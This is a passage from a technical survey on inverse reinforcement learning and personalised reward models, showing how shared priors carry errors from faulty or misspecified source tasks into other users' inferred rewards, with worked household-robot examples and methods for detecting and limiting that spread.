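| Model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
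|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (learns a vector for each user) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Model specialised for the minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

P-RLHF raised accuracy for the minority by 14 points on Personal-LLM and 38 on DSP, with almost no loss for the majority, which supports the optimistic reading. But the last row supports the pessimistic reading, because a model trained further on the minority's data alone predicted their choices 13 to 16 points better than P-RLHF. Their preferences were therefore learnable, and the shared model was still missing part of them. VPL and GPO, which are also personalised, did worse for the Personal-LLM minority than a common reward did.

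Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which sums the loss over all comparisons and so gives common preferences more influence on the shared weights. Their remedy, PAFO, trains specialised models for the majority and minority groups, then trains one model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for its own group. PAFO needs group labels only during training.

Dong and colleagues found the same ordering for a simulated user whose preferences matched the majority vote only 33% of the time. A separate model captured the preferences, a shared personalised model captured them partly, and the common reward failed. In another test, they gave GPO 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user, and its average accuracy approached that of separate models trained on about 100,000. But an average can hide poor accuracy for some users, and GPO scored only 34% for the minority in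 Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

There is less evidence from real people, and it is less clear. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted PRISM's participants into groups that supplied between 18 and 930 comparisons each. Average accuracy was 65.2% with groups weighted equally and 65.3% with comparisons weighted equally, so accuracy was not noticeably lower for small groups. But the method formed these groups itself, and it would have assigned even someone unlike all the other participants to a group. The other members' results could then hide errors in predicting that person's preferences.

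Choosing which answers to show can make a few comparisons more informative. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) learns a mixture prior from earlier students' sessions with a tutoring chatbot and uses it as the starting estimate of each new student's preferences. For each of 24 questions, the system picks two of six teaching styles and the student chooses between the answers. Compared with showing random pairs, this removed 48% of the avoidable loss in answer quality for eight new student profiles and 46% for 350 students with added quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists. A language model simulated all the students, and the quirky ones had traits drawn evenly from a list, so there was no strong majority to pull the system's estimates away from what each student wanted.

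## How a shared prior carries one task's error into others

Partial pooling lowered the average error in the five-homes example, where every demonstration was sound. It works by letting each home's estimate influence all the others, even when that estimate is wrong.

### Three faults

If the learner infers the wrong reward for a source task in one home, for example because a visiting child was steering the robot, the shared prior carries part of that error into the rewards inferred for other homes. To fix this, the designer has to find the faulty task or limit its influence on the prior.

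A prior can also have the wrong shape even if every estimate behind it is perfect, as with the Gaussian fitted to the two groups of owners in the hall-table example. More source tasks don't help, since they only make the estimates of the wrong shape's parameters more precise. The designer needs a more flexible family of priors.

Finally, the new task may differ in kind from the source tasks. A prior that describes family flats accurately can still mislead a robot in a nursing home. Cleaning up the source data wouldn't fix this, so the robot needs a way to rely less on the prior once it gets there.

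### One wrong estimate among five

Suppose all five owners have a true weight of 1 on keeping away from people. To isolate the effect of one mistake, we ignore other noise and assume that four estimates are right and the fifth is too high by 4. As before, each home has one demonstration with noise variance 1, the variance between homes is 0.25, and the shrinkage factor is 0.8.

The average rises by $4/5=0.8$, so each sound home's estimate rises by $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The faulty home's error falls to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times4=1.44$. The total squared error drops from 16 to 3.7, although the four estimates that were correct are now wrong.

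Whether sharing helps depends on how the robot uses the estimated weights. If it takes a detour whenever the weight is above 1.5, then without sharing it behaves wrongly only in the faulty home. With sharing, the estimate is 1.64 in each of the four sound homes and 2.44 in the faulty one, so the robot behaves wrongly in all five.

The outcome changes if the robot estimates the variance between homes from the same data. The five estimates have a sample variance of 3.2, and subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves 2.2. The shrinkage factor is then $1/(1+2.2)=0.31$.

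| Treatment | Error in each sound home | Error in the faulty home | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Complete pooling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Partial pooling, variance fixed at 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 3.7 |
| Partial pooling, variance estimated | 0.25 | 3 | 9.3 |

Estimating the variance protects the sound homes because one outlier makes all the homes look more different from each other, so the model pulls their estimates less strongly toward the shared mean. But this also reduces the benefit of sharing. Ordinary noise would give each sound home an expected squared error of 0.23 with a shrinkage factor of 0.8, and 0.58 with a factor of 0.31.

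Other kinds of sharing spread the mistake differently. A clustering method can put the faulty home in a group of its own, where it affects no other home. If the method puts it in the wrong group, as EM did with drivers on the simulated highway, the error affects every home in that group because their data are pooled completely. Kim and colleagues' method learns a shared constraint by treating whatever the experts do as safe, without averaging, so a single reckless run through the nursery could lift the prohibition in every home.

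### The same error in every source task

Now suppose all five estimates are too high by 4. The group mean is 5 instead of 1, but the spread between homes is unchanged, so comparing the homes doesn't reveal the error. For a new home with sound demonstrations, the shared prior makes the estimate too high by $0.8\times4=3.2$ after one demonstration and $0.2\times4=0.8$ after sixteen. Reducing this error below 0.1 takes more than 156 demonstrations.

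Estimating the variance between homes makes this case worse. Because the five estimates are identical, the estimated variance is zero, and empirical Bayes sets the shrinkage factor to 1. The new home's estimate then keeps the whole error, however many demonstrations its owner records.

A wrong behaviour model can easily produce such an error. Suppose the remote control is hard to use near people. Every owner mildly prefers the detour, by a reward difference of 1, which alone would make them take it 73% of the time. Because they also fear a collision while steering, they take it 99.3% of the time. The exponential model has no term for clumsy controls, so fitting it to these choices explains them by reward alone and gives a difference of about 5. The robot steers itself and doesn't have the owners' difficulty with the controls.

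The figures of 3.2 and 0.8 hold only if the new owner's demonstrations don't contain the error. If the new owner uses the same remote control, the new demonstrations agree with the faulty prior, and the error stays at 4. A mistake that a designer repeats in every known task reward also goes undetected.

Some biases are common to most people. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models led to smaller ones.

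### How wrong the behaviour model has to be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much error a behaviour model can contain before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. In their setting, a person with reward $R$ acts according to a rule $g$. The learner assumes a different rule $f$ and finds a reward $\hat R$ that explains the behaviour perfectly:

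$$f(\hat R)=g(R)$$

The model is robust to the error if every such $\hat R$ is close to $R$, meaning that the two rewards rank all possible policies similarly. The distance between them is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are nearly unrelated.

By this standard, the exponential model is robust to a wrong value of $c$, the constant for how reliably someone picks the better action. But with any error in the discount factor or the environment's dynamics, however small, the model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

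Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 but the owner's is really 0.9, and the robot can go from the hall to the bedroom either directly or through the kitchen. Any reward can be changed by adding $0.95x$ for entering the kitchen and subtracting $x$ for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two changes cancel, so every value of $x$, however large, explains the demonstrations equally well to the learner. With the owner's discount factor, they add $0.95x-0.9x=0.05x$ to the value of the kitchen route, which is a whole point when $x=20$.

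Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of dynamics with a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for pressing "right", so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first reward leads it right and the second leads it left.

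Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behaviour model can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Two weak but opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour, so a small error in the observed policy can lead to inferring the opposite preference.

These are worst-case results, and one bad reward is enough to break a guarantee. Ruling out extreme rewards would help. If $x$ can't exceed 2, the kitchen route's value changes by at most 0.1. A shared prior can make extreme values improbable, but this helps only if the true reward remains probable under it. It may not be if the learner built the prior from source tasks using the same wrong behaviour model.

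An earlier and more encouraging paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that the exponential model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This result assumes unlimited data and correct dynamics and discounting. The owners with the clumsy remote control meet the condition on actions, so the robot would rightly take the detour in their homes.

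Sharing the prior removes that protection, because it transfers the size of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose a new owner also values the detour at 1 but is in a hurry, so the lost time counts for 3 against it. The robot should go straight, but if it uses the weight of 5 from the source homes, it makes the detour.

Even a wrong value of $c$ can do harm once tasks share a prior. Suppose the source owners steer carefully, with $c=3$, while the robot assumes $c=1$. It then infers weights three times too large, such as 6 for speed and 3 for people instead of 2 and 1. In those homes the error is harmless, since every weight grows by the same factor. Now suppose a new owner wants the same things but steers with $c=1$, and has recorded many runs in an empty flat. The robot correctly infers a weight of 2 on speed from these runs, but they involve no people, so it takes the weight of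 3 on people from the prior. It therefore gives people more weight than speed, the reverse of what the owner wants. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model reduces this risk by inferring $c$ separately for each task and fixing the overall size of the reward.

Skalse and Abate describe two attempts to learn the behaviour model from data too. Shah and colleagues learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps and met serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that learning both together from one set of data always allows degenerate solutions if the learner favours whatever is simplest overall. Adding tasks wouldn't obviously solve this, because the learner could attribute a bias that everyone shares to either the reward or the behaviour model in every task.

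### When sharing is worse than not sharing

A prior can do harm without any faulty demonstrations, if an owner is far enough from the group mean. Let the distance be $D$. With $n$ demonstrations and a known group mean, the expected squared error under partial pooling is

$$B^2D^2+(1-B)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $B$ is the shrinkage factor. Separate inference has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Partial pooling is worse when

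$$D^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+2\tau^2$$

With the variances from the five-homes example, the limit is 1.22 for one demonstration and 0.75 for sixteen. Even if the prior is exactly right, about 1.4% of owners lie beyond the first limit and 13% beyond the second. Sharing therefore makes some owners worse off even though it improves the average. With more data, sharing harms more owners, but the losses are smaller.

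If the prior is too narrow, sharing can also produce a larger average error than separate inference. Suppose the true variance between homes is 4 and the robot assumes 0.25. With one demonstration, the average squared error is 2.6, compared with 1 for separate inference. For a nursing home 5 from the mean of the family flats, the average squared error is 16.

Correlations between weights matter as well. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) tests this with bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward. Each task had six actions and ten steps. The average rewards of the first three actions were highly correlated, and so were those of the last three. A learner that estimated only the prior's mean and assumed no correlations levelled off at a much lower reward than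 one that knew the true prior. A learner that also estimated the correlations came close to the one that knew the true prior, but only after 5,000 exploratory tasks.

Mukherjee, Lebedeva and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits*, go further and learn the shape of the prior. In their motivating example, a system recommends one of three diets to people whose metabolism is either low or high, but it can't observe which. The second and third diets each suit a different type. The first is never the best choice, but a person's response to it reveals their type. If the prior treats the three diets separately, the system can't use that response to choose between the other two. In simulations, their flexible prior did better than hierarchical bandits, especially when the hierarchical model's assumptions were wrong. Computing it requires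 two layers of approximation.

### A limit on the damage, for learners that observe rewards

Simchowitz and colleagues also bound what a wrong prior can cost. Their main example is Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible set of rewards from the posterior at each step and takes the action that is best under it. Over $H$ steps, the expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from that with the right prior by at most

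$$2H^2\,d\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions, and $d$ is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event.

The proof has four steps:

1. If both learners use the same correct likelihood, their posteriors differ by at most $2d$ on average at any step.
2. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw, so its action probabilities differ by no more than the posteriors do.
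3. Adding this up over $H$ steps, the distance between the two learners' histories is at most $2Hd$.
4. A different history costs at most $H\Delta$ in reward.

With ten steps, $\Delta=1$ and $d=0.01$, the bound is 2, out of a possible loss of 10. At $d=0.05$ the bound reaches 10 and so rules nothing out. One faulty home shifted the five-homes prior by 0.8, which gives $d=0.58$, far too large for the bound to be useful. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss under some priors is at least a constant fraction of the bound, so no better analysis could remove the factor $H^2$ in general.

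The bound does not cover learning from demonstrations, because its first step requires a correct likelihood. In a bandit, the likelihood describes how noisy the observed rewards are, which a designer can often measure, but in IRL the likelihood is the behaviour model. With the clumsy remote control, the learner could start from exactly the right prior ($d=0$) and still infer the wrong reward. If the behaviour model were correct, the first step would also hold for demonstrations.

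With enough observed rewards, a prior only has to give the truth some small probability, which Simchowitz and colleagues call a "grain of truth". They object that this helps little when each task is short. This condition is still a useful test for the methods in the earlier sections, because several of them give some rewards zero probability.

### What new demonstrations can undo

The table assumes that the new demonstrations are sound and that nobody retrains the shared parts.

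| Form of sharing | What new demonstrations can correct | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | Any weight they inform, more fully as they accumulate | Weights they don't inform |
| Dirichlet process clustering | The choice of group, including a new one | Errors in the reward of the chosen group |
| Meta-learned starting point (MandRIL) | Any reward the network can represent, given enough gradient steps | Directions in which the gradient is zero |
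| Fixed shared component | Nothing in that component | The whole component |
| Latent task variable (PEMIRL) | The value of the variable | The family of rewards it can select |
| Shared basis | The weights on the components | The components |

Errors in the Gaussian prior are the easiest to correct with demonstrations. The prior doesn't rule out any reward, and in the example its influence shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+0.25n)$, again provided that the method sums the evidence from the demonstrations instead of averaging it.

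A fixed shared component is at the other extreme. Glazer and colleagues present it as an advantage that their common-sense reward carries over to new tasks "without additional adaptation". This saves demonstrations if the component is right, but a new owner can't use demonstrations to remove any error it contains.

A shared basis like that of Tran and colleagues can't represent a reward that lies outside its directions. Suppose the basis has two components, "caution", with weights of 2, 2 and 0 on people, the vase and speed, and "hurry", with weights of 0, −1 and 2. A new owner cares only about people, so the true weights are 2, 0 and 0. If the demonstrations are equally informative about all three features, the best fit is 0.56 times caution plus 0.22 times hurry, which gives weights of 1.11, 0.89 and 0.44. The robot will always protect a vase that the owner doesn't care about, and more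 demonstrations will only make it more certain of these weights.

Retraining the shared parts on the new demonstrations would remove this limit, but a correction for one owner could then make other owners' rewards worse, as can happen when ELIRL updates its basis.

### Experiments with corrupted tasks

No published experiment in reward inference appears to corrupt a source task and measure the effect on uncorrupted tasks. The closest tests come from other kinds of meta-learning.

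*Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* (2019) swapped 0, 3 or 10 labels among the training examples of every source task, in the hope that the models would learn to cope with wrong labels. The swaps lowered accuracy on new tasks with correct labels, and there was no sign that they made the models more robust when the new tasks also had wrong labels.

*Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (2025) trained two models to fit sine curves from a few points, with each source task having a 10% or 20% chance of carrying the wrong task label. Compared with training on correct labels, the error roughly doubled for both models at 10%, and at 20% it was 2.8 times as high for one and 3.5 times as high for the other. The equivalent mistake in inverse reinforcement learning is assigning demonstrations to the wrong task, which is realistic for methods that need demonstrations sorted by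 task.

*Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2024) describes training that concentrates on the tasks with the highest losses as sensitive to noisy tasks and vulnerable to outliers. In one of its tests, all the labels were flipped in 60% of the image-classification tasks. In another, one in every 16 tasks was an outlier. Meta Reward Modeling may have the same weakness, because it also gives extra weight to users with high losses.

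Source tasks can harm learning on other tasks even when their data is not corrupted. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023) measured how 300 image-classification tasks affected unseen ones and found both positive and negative transfer. Xu and colleagues' average-gradient pretraining also caused negative transfer, even though the demonstrations were sound.

These results make it likely that errors also spread in meta-learned reward models, but they don't show how far, because an image classifier learns each new task from correct labels, while a reward learner has to interpret behaviour.

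### Limiting the pull of the prior

A Gaussian prior pulls harder on an estimate the further it lies from the group mean. A heavy-tailed prior, which treats large differences as less surprising, doesn't. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, get this effect by replacing the squared penalty with an absolute value. For one demonstration per home, they choose the estimates $\theta_m$ and a common centre $\theta$ to minimise

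$$\sum_m\Big[\tfrac12(\theta_m-y_m)^2+\lambda\,|\theta_m-\theta|\Big]$$

The penalty can't move any home's estimate by more than $\lambda$, and no home can pull on the centre with a force greater than $\lambda$. In the example with one faulty home and $\lambda=1$, the centre rises until the four sound homes balance that force, which happens at $1/4=0.25$. The sound homes then have errors of 0.25 and the faulty home has an error of 3, the same as with an estimated variance. If the faulty home's original error were 40 instead of 4, the sound homes would still move by only 0.25, whereas the Gaussian prior with fixed variance would move them by 6.4.

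Duan and Wang prove a general version. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks are outliers, with data that may be contaminated in any way. Their contribution to the error of a sound task is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\log m+t}{n}}$$

for $m$ tasks with $n$ observations each, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. The square root is about the size of the worst error under separate inference, so a few outliers add only a small fraction of it.

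One drawback is that the faulty home keeps most of its error, because the method can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual owner. The designer also has to choose $\lambda$, and in practice would tune it, because the value in the proof is far too large for small problems. With five homes, one demonstration each and $t=2$, it is about 16, which pools all five homes completely, including the faulty one.

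*Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) points out that such guarantees also rely on data that is informative in every direction. Recordings from an empty flat do not meet this condition.

### Holding some weight in reserve

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse the control groups of old trials, so that fewer patients in a new trial have to receive the control treatment. The old patients may not resemble the new ones. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, therefore mix the prior from the old trials with a vague one:

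$$P(\theta)=(1-w)\,P_{\text{shared}}(\theta)+w\,P_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* explains that if the vague part of the prior has weight $w=0$, the analysis borrows fully from the old trials, and $w=1$ amounts to a separate analysis. For values in between, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the vague part if the new data conflicts with the old.

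If the five homes share an error of 4, the shared prior is centred on 5, while a new home without this error yields an estimate of 1 from its own demonstrations. The designer has put 10% of the prior's weight on a vague Gaussian with the same centre and a variance of 100. One demonstration raises that Gaussian's share to 87%, and the error in the new home's combined estimate is 0.44, compared with 3.2 without the vague Gaussian. After four demonstrations, the error is 0.01, compared with 2.

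When the prior is right, the reserve adds little error. In a home where the group mean really is 1, a noisy estimate of 3 becomes 1.49 with the reserve and 1.40 without it.

*Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* reports that the weight $w$ is hard to determine. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that $w$ should in principle express how much one doubts the old data, but that statisticians often set it to keep the rate of false positives acceptable. The width of the vague prior matters just as much, because making it as wide as possible for safety stops it from working as a safeguard. With a variance of a million instead of 100, it spreads its probability so thinly that its share after one demonstration is only 7%, and the error is still 3.0.

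A Dirichlet process gives less weight to new groups as source tasks accumulate. With $\alpha=1$, the weight falls from 10% after nine demonstrations to 0.1% after 999, so a large collection of source tasks makes the model less likely to assign an unusual owner to a new group.

It also matters whether the reserve covers each weight separately or the whole reward. With separate reserves, demonstrations in an empty flat leave the weight on guests exactly as the shared prior had it. With one reserve for the whole reward, if an owner's runs contradict the prior about speed, the robot also becomes less certain of the prior's prediction about guests. It can't learn the right weight on guests from those runs, but its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask.

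### Leaving out one task at a time

The designer can look for faulty source tasks by leaving out each home in turn and predicting its estimate from the other four. In the example with one faulty home, the prediction for that home is 1, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so its actual estimate of 5 is 3.2 standard deviations away. Each sound home is 0.8 standard deviations from its prediction.

The check weakens quickly as more homes share the error. If two homes are too high by 4, each is 2.4 standard deviations from its prediction. If three are too high, they are only 1.6 standard deviations away while the two sound homes are 2.4 away, so a designer who removed the outliers would remove the sound homes. If all five share the error, no home stands out.

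With $M$ tasks, this takes $M$ extra rounds of training, which is quick for five numbers but slow for a network that took 40 hours to train. Some tasks can also do harm only in combination, and 20 source tasks have about a million subsets. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (2023) avoids training on every subset by fitting a model that predicts how well each one would serve a target task. It gives each source task a relevance score and keeps those whose scores pass a threshold. Measuring performance requires reliable data from the target task, which a new owner with three demonstrations can't supply.

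Discarding outliers is the greater danger, because an outlier may be an atypical user whose demonstrations are sound. Removing that user's data narrows the prior and makes reward inference less accurate for the next similar user.

### Checking new demonstrations against the prior

The robot can also test the prior in each new home. If the prior is centred on 5 and the first demonstration yields an estimate of 1, the gap is 3.6 standard deviations, a clear sign that the prior may not fit that home.

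This test can miss smaller errors. When one faulty home has shifted the prior by 0.8, the gap in a typical new home is 0.7 standard deviations after one demonstration. More demonstrations in that home cannot raise it above 1.6, because owners differ from one another. To detect the error, the designer would have to combine results from many homes. The average over ten new homes, with one demonstration each, is off by 2.3 standard deviations.

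A warning doesn't show whether the fault lies in the source tasks, the shape of the prior or the new demonstrations, and some homes will trigger one by chance when nothing is wrong. The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence. If the new owner uses the same clumsy remote control as the others, the demonstrations will match the prior perfectly, so an error in the behaviour model will go undetected. Finding such an error takes a different kind of evidence, such as the owner's judgement of what the robot did on its own. Skalse and Abate likewise recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

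### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

None of these checks helps with a feature that never varied in the new owner's recordings, because the recordings contain no evidence about its weight to compare with the prior. But the robot can identify such features, since the posterior for their weights is as wide as the prior. If no guests appeared in the recordings, for example, the robot can ask the owner how close to guests it may go, or request a demonstration with a guest in the room.

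One answer with little noise can remove most of the inherited error. If the answer has a noise variance of 0.05 and the variance between homes is again 0.25, the shrinkage factor is $0.05/0.30=0.17$, so an inherited error of 0.8 falls to 0.13 and an inherited error of 4 falls to 0.67.

Questions take up the owner's time, which sharing a prior was meant to save, and a reward with hundreds of features has far too many to ask about. The robot should therefore ask about a feature's weight only when plausible values of that weight would lead to different actions in a situation that is likely to arise. Owners may also misjudge how they would feel about a robot brushing past their guests. The robot can ask only about features its designer included, so if the reward has no term for noise, the robot will never find out that the owner works nights.
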